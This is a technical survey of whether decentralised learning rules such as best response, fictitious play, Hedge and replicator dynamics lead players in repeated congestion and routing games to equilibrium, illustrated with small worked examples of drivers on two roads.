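# Repeated congestion games: does decentralised learning lead to equilibrium?

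## Congestion games, equilibrium and the meanings of convergence

In a congestion game, many players share resources that become slower or more expensive as more players use them. Each player picks a set of resources, and the player's cost is the sum of the costs of those resources. The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. When the resources are the links of a network and each player picks a path from an origin to a destination, the game is called a routing game. The usual example is drivers crossing a city, but the players can also be packets crossing a communication network.

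An equilibrium of such a game is a state in which no player can lower its cost by changing only its own choice. Economists and traffic engineers have long known how to describe and compute these states, but how players would reach one is a separate problem. Commuters drive, notice how long the trip took, and perhaps try another road the next day, without solving the game. Researchers study repeated congestion games to find out whether such uncoordinated behaviour leads to equilibrium.

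Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide over alternative routes. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop thought the first was quite likely in practice because he assumed that "traffic will tend to settle down" into a state where no driver can gain by changing route, but the paper does not explain how this would happen.

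In *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a 1955 report published as a book by Yale University Press in 1956, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten expressed the first criterion mathematically. They constructed an optimisation problem whose solutions are exactly the traffic patterns that meet it (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004, *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*). In 1973 Robert Rosenthal defined the congestion game with finitely many players and proved that it always has an equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied the wider class of potential games and proved that every finite game with an exact potential (explained below) is equivalent to some congestion game.

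### Two roads and six drivers

Suppose six drivers each choose between two roads, A and B, that join the same two towns. Each driver's delay on road A equals the number of drivers on it, so if four drivers take it, each has a delay of 4. On road B, each driver's delay is twice the number of drivers on it.

If four drivers take A and two take B, each driver's cost is 4. A driver who switched from A to B would be the third there, with a cost of 6, and one who switched from B to A would be the fifth, with a cost of 5. Neither switch lowers the driver's cost, so 4:2 is an equilibrium split, and the only one. The table shows four of the seven possible splits. Its last column gives the deviation gain, which is the most that any one driver could reduce their own cost by switching alone.

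| Drivers on A : B | Cost on A | Cost on B | Potential | Total cost | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 0 | 6 | (empty) | 21 | 36 | 4 |
| 5 : 1 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 : 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 : 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 | 2 |

This is an atomic game, meaning that it has finitely many players and each noticeably affects the others. The equilibrium determines the load on each route but not which drivers take it. The two drivers on B can be chosen in fifteen ways, and each gives a separate pure equilibrium, in which no driver randomises.

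The game also has mixed equilibria, in which drivers choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose everyone takes A with probability p. On average, 5p of the other five drivers take A, so a given driver's expected cost is 1 + 5p on A and 2(1 + 5(1 − p)) on B. The two are equal at p = 11/15, where each driver's expected cost is about 4.67. This is higher than the 4 each driver incurs in a pure equilibrium, because drivers who randomise independently sometimes crowd onto the same route.

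The table shows Rosenthal's potential. Each road contributes the sum of the costs a driver would face on it at loads of 1, 2 and so on up to the present load. At 4:2, the potential is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) for A plus (2 + 4) for B, which makes 16. When a driver switches roads, the old road's sum loses its last term, which equals the driver's old cost, and the new road's sum gains a term equal to the driver's new cost. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost.

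The table shows this. When the split changes from 6:0 to 5:1, the switching driver's cost falls from 6 to 2 and the potential falls from 21 to 17, so both fall by 4. From 5:1 to 4:2, both fall by 1. From 3:3 to 4:2, a driver moves from B to A and their cost falls from 6 to 4, while the potential falls from 18 to 16.

A finite game has finitely many states, so some state has the lowest potential, and no single driver can gain by leaving it. This proves that a pure equilibrium exists and that any series of improving switches, made one at a time, must end.

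The potential differs from the total cost. The total cost falls by 9 when the split changes from 6:0 to 5:1, because the five drivers who stay on A gain too. The change in potential matches the switcher's saving only when one driver switches at a time. Suppose all six drivers start on A and each notices that B would cost 2. If they all move on the same day, each has a cost of 12, and the potential doubles from 21 to 42. The next day A looks attractive to everyone again. Most of the difficulty in the repeated game comes from players adjusting simultaneously.

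### A continuum of drivers

In a nonatomic game the players form a continuum, and no single player affects the loads. For the two roads, let x be the share of traffic on A. The cost is then x on road A and 2(1 − x) on road B. An equilibrium in this setting is called a Wardrop equilibrium. When both roads are in use, it requires x = 2(1 − x), so x = 2/3 and each road has a cost of 2/3.

With infinitely many infinitesimal drivers, the sums in the potential become integrals, which equal x²/2 for road A and (1 − x)² for road B. The potential's slope in x is x − 2(1 − x), the cost of A minus the cost of B, so moving traffic from the road with the higher cost to the other lowers the potential. The slope is zero at x = 2/3, where the potential reaches its minimum of 1/3.

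The general argument is much the same. A road's contribution to the potential is the integral of its cost from zero up to its load. Costs never fall as load rises, so each integral is a convex function of load (it curves upward or runs straight). The loads depend linearly on how the traffic divides, so the whole potential is convex too. Shifting a little traffic from one path to another changes the potential at a rate equal to the difference between the two path costs. No such shift can lower the potential exactly when every path in use is a cheapest path. This condition holds at every minimum, and because the potential is convex, any point where it holds is a global minimum. The equilibria and the minimisers are therefore the same set.

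*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) gives an example on a larger network with nine links and two populations of drivers, who have different origins and destinations but share some links. The first population splits between two paths that each cost 1.14 and leaves a direct link empty because it would cost 2.00 even without traffic. The second population uses all three of its paths, which each cost 1.22.

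Whether the link loads in equilibrium are unique depends on the cost functions. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, note that if costs strictly increase with load, the load on every link is unique, although different combinations of paths may produce it. If costs are constant over some range of loads, the link loads may vary between equilibria, but the link costs do not.

Atomic games, by contrast, can have equilibria with different loads and total costs. Suppose just two drivers choose between roads A and B. If both take A, each has a cost of 2 and would have the same cost on B, so neither gains by moving. If they take one road each, the cost is 1 on A and 2 on B, and the driver on B would still have a cost of 2 after moving to A. Both splits are equilibria, with total costs of 4 and 3. Such differences fade as the number of players grows, because the equilibria of a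 finite network game approach Wardrop equilibrium, a result that Correa and Stier-Moses credit to Haurie and Marcotte.

The model leaves out some features of real roads. For example, traffic on one street can slow traffic on a cross street, so a link's cost can depend on loads elsewhere. A potential still exists if any two links affect each other equally. Without that symmetry, as Correa and Stier-Moses explain, equilibria can still exist, but in general they do not solve a convex optimisation problem, and arguments that rely on a falling potential no longer apply.

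### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the six drivers it is 1 if only pure equilibria count, because every pure equilibrium has a total cost of 24, which is also the minimum. If mixed equilibria count too, it is at least 7/6, because the mixed equilibrium worked out above has an expected total cost of 28. With two drivers on the same roads, the price of anarchy is 4/3.

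In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described a case where the loss appears with a continuum of drivers. One road has a constant cost of 1, and the other has a cost equal to the fraction of drivers who use it. Everybody takes the second road, since its cost never exceeds 1, and the total cost is 1. Splitting the drivers evenly would reduce the total to 3/4. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is again 4/3, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no nonatomic routing game with straight-line (affine) costs has a higher ratio.

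Correa and Stier-Moses reproduce a short proof. Write f for a link's load at equilibrium, f* for its load in the best arrangement, and t for its cost function. Drivers at equilibrium already use the cheapest paths. If costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, then, moving everyone to the best arrangement could not reduce the bill:

Σ f · t(f) ≤ Σ f* · t(f)

The right-hand side exceeds the true optimal total by the sum over links of f* · (t(f) − t(f*)). If a link's travel time t has slope a, its term is a · f* · (f − f*). This is at most a · f²/4, and so at most a quarter of the total travel time on that link at equilibrium. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimum plus a quarter of itself, which means it is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

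The bound depends on the shape of the cost functions, not on the layout of the network. If the cost of Pigou's second road is a power of its load, the ratio grows without limit as the power increases. The ratio can also be higher in atomic games than in nonatomic ones, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the worst ratio for atomic games with linear costs is 2.5.

### Learning rules, regret and feedback

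In the repeated game the players choose at the same time, round after round, and adjust in between. A learning rule is a recipe that turns a player's past observations into its next choice, or into probabilities for its next choice. Hedge, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights update, is the rule that theorists have studied most closely in this setting. A player using it holds a probability p(i) for each option i. After a round in which option i cost c(i), the new probability is

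p(i) · exp(−η c(i)) / Σⱼ p(j) · exp(−η c(j))

The numerator reduces the probability of a high-cost option more than that of a low-cost one, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size, or learning rate, η sets how strongly one round's costs change the probabilities.

Krichene and colleagues also derive Hedge as the solution of an optimisation problem. The new probabilities minimise the expected cost, calculated from the last round's costs, plus 1/η times a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Without it, the player would switch to whichever option had the lowest cost in the last round. As η approaches zero, the player stops responding to new costs.

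The continuum version of the two roads shows the effect of the step size. If every driver starts by choosing A with probability 1/2, A costs 0.5 and B costs 1. With η = 1, the share on A rises to 0.622, then 0.653, then 0.662, approaching 2/3. With η = 5, it overshoots to 0.924, then falls to 0.204. Different papers can use different scales for the step size. Krichene and colleagues divide costs by an upper bound before applying the rule. Since the highest possible cost on these roads is 2, η = 1 here is a step size of 2 in their units.

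Theorists usually judge a learning rule by its regret. A player's regret after T rounds is its total cost minus the total cost of the best single choice in hindsight. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round approaches zero or becomes negative as T grows, whatever the other players do. This is a fairly modest standard because it compares the player with one fixed option rather than the best option for each round.

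Krichene and colleagues use a discounted version that gives later rounds less weight. They apply the same weights when they average play, so the average reflects early rounds more than later ones. For example, if round t has weight 1/t, the first thousand of a million rounds carry about half the total weight.

Rules also differ in the information they need. With full feedback, the player learns after each round what every option cost. With semi-bandit feedback, it learns the cost of each resource it used, such as the delay on every link of its path. With bandit feedback, it learns only its own total cost. On the two roads, semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same because each path is a single link. A player with bandit feedback must occasionally try options that seem worse, because it can't learn their costs any other way.

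Krichene and colleagues assume full feedback and justify it for road traffic by noting that agencies and online services already publish delays. Their drivers need not know the loads or the cost functions. The assumption fits nonatomic games better, because one driver's switch does not change the delays. At the 5:1 split, a driver on A who sees a published delay of 2 on road B would expect to save 3 by switching, but the switch would raise B's cost to 4 and save only 1. In an atomic game, full feedback therefore has to mean the cost the player would incur after switching, including the player's own effect on the load.

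### What it means to converge

The strongest claim is that daily play converges, meaning that the state in the current round approaches equilibrium and stays close to it. The literature calls this last-iterate convergence, and Krichene and colleagues call it strong convergence. Wardrop's phrase about settling down suggests this kind of convergence.

A weaker claim is that average play converges, where average play is the mean of the states over all rounds so far (the Cesàro mean, in mathematical terms). Suppose the share of traffic on A alternates for ever:

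1/3, 1, 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1, …

The running averages are 1/3, 2/3, 5/9, 2/3, 3/5, 2/3 and so on, converging to the equilibrium share of 2/3, but no single day is close to equilibrium. On odd days A has a cost of 1/3 and B a cost of 4/3, and on even days A has a cost of 1 and B a cost of 0. The average cost per driver is 1 every day, 50% more than the equilibrium cost of 2/3.

The same sequence shows that average play can reach equilibrium while players still have substantial regret. Someone who always took the same road, whichever it was, would have an average travel time of 2/3 per day, so regret across the population is 1/3 per day. Theorems about no-regret rules go in the other direction, from vanishing regret to the behaviour of averages.

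A third claim, intermediate between these two, is that play is near equilibrium on all but a vanishing share of rounds. Suppose 2/3 of drivers take A every day except days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when everyone does. There are 10 such days in the first thousand and 20 in the first million. Average play converges, and a day picked at random from a long run would almost certainly be in equilibrium. Daily play does not converge, because the exceptional days keep recurring, and on each of them a driver could save the whole cost of the trip by switching to the empty road.

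"Near" also needs a measure. Many results use the deviation gain and call a state an ε-equilibrium when this gain is at most ε. For example, at x = 0.7, A costs 0.7 and B costs 0.6, so the state is a 0.1-equilibrium. Once ε is fixed, the speed of convergence can be measured as the number of rounds until the deviation gain falls below ε, or until it does so on most days.

In a nonatomic game, convergence of daily play implies convergence on most rounds, which in turn implies convergence of average play, because the set of equilibria is convex and an average of points near a convex set is also near it. The second implication can fail in an atomic game. Suppose the six drivers follow a three-day cycle in which a different pair takes B each day and the other four take A. Play is an exact equilibrium every day, and each driver takes A two days out of three. But if all six instead chose A independently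 with probability 2/3, a driver's expected cost would be 4.33 on A and 5.33 on B, so this would not be an equilibrium.

The rotation also illustrates a fourth sense of convergence, in which the aggregate loads settle while individuals keep switching. The roads carry four and two cars every day, but no driver stays on one road. In a nonatomic game this can happen without organised rotation. Krichene and colleagues prove that when a continuum of players randomise independently, the loads equal their expected values with probability one. If every driver takes A with probability 2/3, A carries exactly two thirds of the traffic each day, though its users change.

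For a finite population this is only an approximation, and with six drivers it is a poor one. At the mixed equilibrium, where each driver takes A with probability 11/15, the 4:2 split occurs on about 31 per cent of days. The loads therefore vary from day to day even though the probabilities stay fixed. With 6,000 drivers each choosing A with probability 2/3, the share on A would typically differ from its mean by about 0.6 of a percentage point. A roadside counter would record this as steady traffic, but would not show whether the same people drove past each morning.

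## Proofs about players who switch one at a time

The simplest convergence proof for congestion games covers players who switch one at a time. Each switch that lowers the mover's own cost also lowers the potential, so no state can repeat. Because there are finitely many states, every sequence of such switches must end, which game theorists call the finite improvement property. The sequence can end only at a state where no player can lower their own cost by switching, which is a pure equilibrium.

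This is convergence of daily play to an exact equilibrium, though in some games it takes exponentially many switches. The players need not pick their best option, only a better one, and costs need not even rise with load. The proof does rely on these assumptions:

- The numbers of players and options are finite. With a continuum of players, the potential could keep falling for ever by smaller and smaller amounts.
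- Only one player switches at a time.
- Every switch strictly lowers the mover's cost, counting the mover's own effect on the load.
- As long as somebody can improve, somebody eventually does.
- Everyone has the same cost on a given resource, every player adds one unit of load, and the cost functions stay fixed from round to round.

The third assumption fails easily. It fails in the game with two drivers on roads A and B, for example, if the drivers compare published delays. When both are on A, each has a delay of 2 and the published delay on the empty road B is 0, so one of them moves to B and has a delay of 2 there. The published delay on A is now 1, so that driver moves back and has a delay of 2 again. These moves can repeat for ever, and none of them reduces the delay of the driver who makes it.

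The proof also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. If both drivers start on A and count their own effect correctly, neither moves. If both start on B, one moves to A and they stop at the equilibrium with the lower total cost.

### When everyone switches at once

If all six drivers in the larger example start on A and each chooses the better road for the next day, they all cross to B, find A empty, cross back, and repeat this forever. Every split except 4:2 leads into this cycle within a day. Each driver's cost alternates between 6 and 12, averaging 9, compared with 4 at a pure equilibrium. The drivers' average play is not an equilibrium either. Each driver is on A half the time, but if all six chose A independently with probability 1/2, a driver's expected cost would be 3.5 on A and 7 on B.

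Inertia fixes this. Suppose each driver who would gain by moving does so with probability 1/2 each day. From 6:0, the drivers reach the equilibrium split if exactly two of them move, which has probability 15/64. Otherwise, they try again from the new split. The expected time from 6:0 to equilibrium is about 3.5 days. With a moving probability of 0.9, it is about 24 days, because most of the drivers still tend to move on the same day.

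The finite improvement argument explains why this works in general. On any day when the players are not at equilibrium, there is some chance that exactly one of them makes an improving switch, which lowers the potential. From every state, there is at least some fixed positive probability that a run of such days will occur and end at equilibrium. The chance that the players have not yet reached equilibrium therefore shrinks geometrically, and once they reach it, nobody wants to move.

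### Fictitious play

The drivers described so far react only to what happened the day before. In fictitious play, each player counts how often every other player has chosen each option, assumes that the others will choose independently at random with those frequencies, and picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that these frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every game whose best responses match those of a game where all players share one payoff function. Congestion games qualify because of the potential. Whatever a driver believes about the others, the expected cost difference between two roads equals the expected difference in potential, so the driver would make the same choice if the potential were the driver's cost.

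Once the players share an objective, the expected potential tends to fall as the frequencies change. After t rounds, one more observation changes the frequencies by roughly 1/t. Each player's best response therefore lowers the expected potential by about 1/t times what that player could save against the current frequencies. When several players move together, their combined effect includes products of two small changes, but these are only of order 1/t². The 1/t² terms have a finite sum over all rounds, while the sum of 1/t is infinite, so if the possible savings stayed above some fixed positive level, the potential would fall without limit. This is impossible in a finite game. The savings also cannot keep returning to that level, because the frequencies change more and more slowly.

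The theorem concerns average play, and play on individual days can still be very bad for the drivers. Suppose all six start on A. Each then believes that the others always take A, and chooses B. From then on, all six choose A whenever its past frequency is below 11/15 and B whenever it is above. The frequency converges to 11/15, the probability of A in the mixed equilibrium. But as long as the drivers break ties the same way, all six are on the same road every day, and their average cost approaches 7.6, compared with about 4.67 if they randomised independently. Fudenberg and Kreps raised this objection in 1993 using a coordination game, which *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* discusses.

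Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game and from almost every starting point. Convergence is slower for a commuter who chooses once a day. Each new observation counts for less, so continuous time corresponds to the logarithm of the number of days, t, and the exponential rate becomes something like a power of 1/t. Outside potential games, convergence depends on the game. Berger (2006) recalls that Robinson proved convergence for two-player zero-sum games, while Shapley found a game with three options per player in which the frequencies never converge.

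### Adding inertia to a long memory

Fictitious play also requires a lot of information, since each driver has to record what every other driver did. Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, studied a variant that requires less. Each player treats the others as a group and uses the frequencies of their combined choices. The player only has to keep one number per option, the average cost it would have had by choosing that option in every round so far.

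An example in Marden's dissertation, *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (2007), shows that the difference can matter. Three players share one payoff and choose between a and b. Under ordinary fictitious play, they all choose a on the first day and b on the second. The second state is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviated alone would lose, yet two of them leave it on the third day. Each player has by then chosen a and b equally often, so a player who treats the other two as independent assigns probability 1/4 to each of two combinations that never occurred, one of which would lead to a payoff of −100. The joint version counts only combinations that occurred, and once the players reach a strict equilibrium, they repeat it for ever.

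On the two roads, though, the joint version produces the same choices as ordinary fictitious play, because costs are linear in the number of drivers. The six drivers still all switch roads together. Marden and colleagues therefore add inertia. A player whose last choice is still a best response repeats it. Any other player switches to a best response with a probability that may vary between two fixed bounds, one above 0 and the other below 1. Marden and colleagues prove that daily play then converges to a pure equilibrium with probability one in every finite potential game where no player is ever indifferent between two options. The six-driver game meets this condition, but the two-driver game does not, because when one driver is on A, the other has a cost of 2 on either road.

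Marden gives a short proof of the same result for players who discount older rounds. Because of inertia, there is some chance that all players repeat their choices for so many rounds that earlier ones hardly affect their averages. Those averages then favour the same options as the present state does. There is then some chance that exactly one dissatisfied player switches, which lowers the potential, and the process repeats until nobody is dissatisfied.

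Marden simulated this discounted version with 100 drivers choosing among ten parallel roads. Dissatisfied drivers switched with probability 0.5, and the latest day had a weight of 3 per cent. Traffic fluctuated at first and then stabilised within the 200 simulated days, with roughly equal costs on all ten roads. Marden calls inertia "simply a proof device" and thinks some games would converge without it. However, drivers who start out identical will keep making the same choices as each other unless something makes them act differently.

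### Rare errors

In log-linear learning, players again move one at a time, but they can make mistakes. In each round, one randomly drawn player reconsiders while the others repeat their last choices. The player picks option i with probability proportional to exp(−β c(i)), where c(i) is the player's cost of choosing i given the others' current choices. The formula resembles the one in Hedge, but it ignores earlier costs. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the probability of a best response approaches 1.

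Play never settles permanently, because errors keep recurring. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) explain in *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* that the long-run share of time in each state is exactly proportional to exp(−βΦ), where Φ is the state's potential. When two states differ in one player's choice, the ratio of the probabilities of moving in the two directions depends only on the difference in that player's cost, which equals the difference in potential. If the shares of time follow the formula, moves in the two directions therefore balance, and the shares stay the same.

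For the six drivers, this puts play at an equilibrium split about 75 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 98 per cent when β = 3. Completely random choices would give 23 per cent.

When a game has several equilibria, the rule favours those with the best potential because players are less likely to leave them by mistake. Maddux and colleagues give a two-player example with two pure equilibria. A player who leaves the better one by mistake is worse off by at least 4, while one who leaves the other may be worse off by only 2. The corresponding probabilities are of order exp(−4β) and exp(−2β), so as β rises the players spend nearly all their time at the better equilibrium.

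Maddux and colleagues call the state with the best potential "efficient", but in a congestion game that state may not have the lowest total cost. In the two-driver game, three of the four states tie for the lowest potential, and one of them has both drivers on A. As errors become rare, the pair spends a third of its time in that state, where the total cost is 4 instead of 3.

The exact formula also requires that players revise one at a time and can compare all their options. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, examined how far one can relax these conditions while the learning process still favours outcomes with the best potential.

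### Games without a potential

Real drivers differ. Some mind a crowded road more than others do, and a lorry takes up more room than a car. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which each player picks a single resource but has its own cost function for it. An improvement cycle needs only two players and three roads. The following costs satisfy Milchtaich's conditions:

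- Driver 1 has a cost of 1 on road 1 when alone there and 4 when sharing it. Roads 2 and 3 always cost this driver 2 and 3.
- Driver 2 has a cost of 1 on road 2 when alone there and 4 when sharing it. Roads 1 and 3 always cost this driver 2 and 3.

| Roads of drivers 1 and 2 | Next switch | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | Driver 1 to road 2 | 3 → 2 |
| 2, 2 | Driver 2 to road 3 | 4 → 3 |
| 2, 3 | Driver 1 to road 1 | 2 → 1 |
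| 1, 3 | Driver 2 to road 1 | 3 → 2 |
| 1, 1 | Driver 1 to road 3 | 4 → 3 |
| 3, 1 | Driver 2 to road 2 | 2 → 1 |

After the sixth switch, the drivers are back on their original routes. A potential would have to fall at each switch and still end at its original value, which is impossible, so this game has no potential.

This game still has pure equilibria, for example driver 1 on road 1 and driver 2 on road 2. In the first row of the table, driver 1 would reach that equilibrium at once by choosing the best road instead of just a better one. With three players, even best responses can cycle. But Milchtaich proves that if costs never fall with load, a pure equilibrium always exists and, from every state, some sequence of best responses leads to one. Players who move one at a time in a sufficiently random order therefore reach equilibrium with probability one. With only two roads, the finite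 improvement property still holds.

In these single-resource games, a pure equilibrium still exists when players have different weights, as long as everyone has the same cost functions. Combining different weights with personal cost functions can remove every pure equilibrium. Milchtaich constructs a game with three drivers of weights 1, 2 and 3. Each driver chooses between a common road and one alternative, and two of the drivers have the same alternative. Driver 1 prefers the common road exactly when driver 3 is off it, driver 2 when driver 1 is off it, and driver 3 when driver 2 is off it. If driver 1 is on the common road, driver 2 stays off, driver 3 goes on, and driver 1 wants to leave. The game has no pure equilibrium, so no learning rule can make daily play settle at one.

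Small departures from a potential game may matter less. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) show in *Dynamics in near-potential games* that games close to a potential game share many of its dynamical properties.

### No universal rule

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved an impossibility result for games in general in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. Best response, fictitious play and log-linear learning are all uncoupled.

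The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules in which each player's strategy changes as a smooth function of the current state alone. It also requires the equilibrium to be linearly stable, meaning that small disturbances die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give examples of games with a single equilibrium and prove that no such uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium from every starting point in all games close to them. They do not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

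In one of their examples, three players form a ring. Each has two actions and wants to differ from the next player. At the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a point where player 1 uses a slightly different probability and the other two still use 1/2. A rule that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at rest at this point. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest there in the original game.

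Near the original equilibrium, then, each of the three players has a rate of change that does not depend on their own probability. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

None of this contradicts the convergence proofs for congestion games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-person potential games among the exceptions, because anyone who knows that a game has a potential already knows something about the other players' payoffs.

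Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, show that players who can move at random need to remember only the last two rounds to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but that remembering one round is not enough. If everybody has just repeated their previous choice and a player's own choice is a best response, the player repeats it again. Otherwise the player picks an option at random. Because this amounts to blind search, the six drivers would need about 275 days on average to settle, compared with 3.5 days for best responses with inertia.

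## Proofs about large populations that adjust gradually, and day-to-day traffic models

Inertia lets the six drivers settle because not all of them move on the same day. With a continuum of drivers, theorists can go further and let only a tiny fraction reconsider at any moment. Traffic then changes smoothly, following a differential equation. Proofs about such equations are fairly simple, but they leave out the overshooting that can occur when commuters choose once a day. Transport engineers have studied that problem with their own models.

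### Copying drivers with lower costs

Suppose drivers on the two continuum roads meet in random pairs and compare costs. The driver with the higher cost copies the other's choice with a probability proportional to the difference. A share x of drivers is on A, so mixed pairs, with one driver from each road, form in proportion to x(1 − x). In such a pair, the driver on B has a cost of 2(1 − x) and the driver on A has a cost of x, a difference of 2 − 3x. If this is positive, traffic moves to A, and if it is negative, traffic moves to B. Up to a constant that sets the unit of time,

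dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)

This is the replicator equation for the two roads. On any network, the share of drivers on a route grows at a percentage rate equal to the average travel time minus that route's travel time. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 to describe how genotypes spread through a population. Krichene and colleagues derive it both from imitation and as the limit of Hedge as step sizes shrink to zero, so it is useful for proving that Hedge converges.

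The potential falls along every path of the equation. Its slope on the two roads is 3x − 2, and multiplying this by the speed dx/dt gives

dΦ/dt = −x(1 − x)(2 − 3x)²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of cost across drivers. The same holds on larger networks, with the variance taken within each population of drivers who share an origin and destination. The potential therefore keeps falling until all drivers within each population have the same cost.

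Equal costs do not guarantee an equilibrium, however. The equation for the two roads has three rest points: x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. At x = 1, everyone is on road A at a cost of 1. Road B is empty and would have a cost of 0, but nobody switches to it because there is nobody on B to copy. Fischer and Vöcking (2004), who applied these methods to selfish routing in *On the Evolution of Selfish Routing*, called such states restricted equilibria because they would be equilibria if the unused routes did not exist.

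### Starting with every route in use

On the two roads, a few drivers on B are enough to prevent convergence to the bad rest point at x = 1. Near that point, drivers on B have a cost of almost 0 while the average is almost 1, so their share grows exponentially. Convergence can still be slow if very few drivers start on A. The share on A takes 3.3 units of time to reach one half if it starts at 1 per cent, and 5.6 if it starts at 0.01 per cent.

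Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, proved that the replicator equation leads to a Wardrop equilibrium from every start at which all routes are in use. Their proof uses the relative entropy, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current traffic from an equilibrium. For the two roads it is

H = (2/3) · ln((2/3)/x) + (1/3) · ln((1/3)/(1 − x))

H is zero at the equilibrium and infinite when either road is empty. Along the replicator path, its rate of change is −(2 − 3x)²/3. Unlike the rate for the potential, this has no factor x(1 − x), so it does not vanish at the two bad rest points, where one road is empty. Since H starts finite and can only fall, traffic can never approach a state in which either road is empty.

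On a general network, because the potential is convex, H falls at a rate at least equal to the current gap between the potential and its minimum. H cannot fall by more than its starting value, and the gap never grows, so after time T the gap is at most the starting value of H divided by T. For one population of unit size that starts evenly spread over M routes, this bound is ln(M)/T.

The entropy argument also shows that traffic following the replicator equation converges to a single equilibrium, rather than only to the set of equilibria. There can be many equilibria even if costs strictly increase with load. Suppose drivers pass through two pairs of parallel roads, one after the other. The equilibrium loads fix how many drivers take each road, but not how many take each combination of roads. A path could in principle approach the set of equilibria and drift along it forever, and Mertikopoulos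 and Moustakas give an example of a different system that does this. In the replicator equation, however, the entropy relative to every equilibrium falls. The path comes arbitrarily close to at least one equilibrium, so its entropy relative to that equilibrium must fall to zero, and the path converges there. *Selfish routing revisited* adds that almost every path converges to an equilibrium at an exponential rate.

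These results weaken when link delays fluctuate randomly, for reasons unrelated to traffic, because an equilibrium that uses several routes is then no longer a rest point. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that an equilibrium remains stable under noise of any size if every population uses a single route that is strictly better than the alternatives. Users who learn slowly enough converge to it with probability one. If the equilibrium is mixed and the network has no redundant combinations of paths, slow learners instead spend most of their time near it in the long run.

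### A general condition for convergence

The potential argument does not depend on imitation. In *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, Sandholm (2000) identified the property that makes it work, positive correlation. In terms of costs, this property requires that the sum, over all routes, of growth rate times cost be negative whenever traffic is shifting between routes. On the two roads, this means that traffic shifts towards the road with the lower cost. Route costs are the slopes of the potential, so the sum is the potential's rate of change.

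Sandholm proves that under any smooth rule with positive correlation, every path in a potential game approaches a connected set of rest points, where traffic stops shifting between routes. Traffic therefore cannot cycle or become chaotic. Sandholm adds a condition called noncomplacency, which guarantees that every rest point is an equilibrium. Under both conditions, traffic approaches the set of equilibria from every starting point.

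The replicator equation has positive correlation but is complacent. Sandholm considers this complacency "unreasonable in most economic contexts", because somebody should eventually notice a better option. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas defend it, arguing that people have no information about a route they do not use, so a simple rule based on local information would not lead them to try it. The disagreement is partly about what drivers can observe. If the travel time on an empty road were published, drivers could choose that road without having another driver to copy.

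Sandholm's theorem also covers games in which a resource's cost falls as more people use it. The potential need not be convex in these games, and some equilibria can be unstable. For example, suppose the cost of each of two options falls by the same amount for every additional user. An even split is an equilibrium, but once one option has slightly more users, its cost is lower and everyone moves to it. Sandholm shows that sets of states where the potential has a local minimum are stable.

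If a 1 per cent rise in load raises cost by the same percentage on every road and at every load, the potential is proportional to the total cost. On the two roads, cost is proportional to load, so the total cost is twice the potential. Drivers who reduce their own costs therefore also reduce the total cost, and the equilibrium at x = 2/3 is the split with the lowest total cost. Pigou's roads do not meet this condition, because one has a constant cost and the other does not.

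### Smith's rule

Smith (1984), in *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, studied drivers who need nobody to copy. They move from each route to every cheaper one at a rate proportional to the saving. On the two roads, if A is cheaper,

dx/dt = (1 − x)(2 − 3x)

and if B is cheaper, dx/dt = −x(3x − 2). The only difference from the replicator is that the share of drivers already on the cheaper road has dropped out. At x = 0 the replicator stands still, while under Smith's rule traffic moves to A at speed 2. Starting from an empty road A, half the drivers are there after 0.69 units of time.

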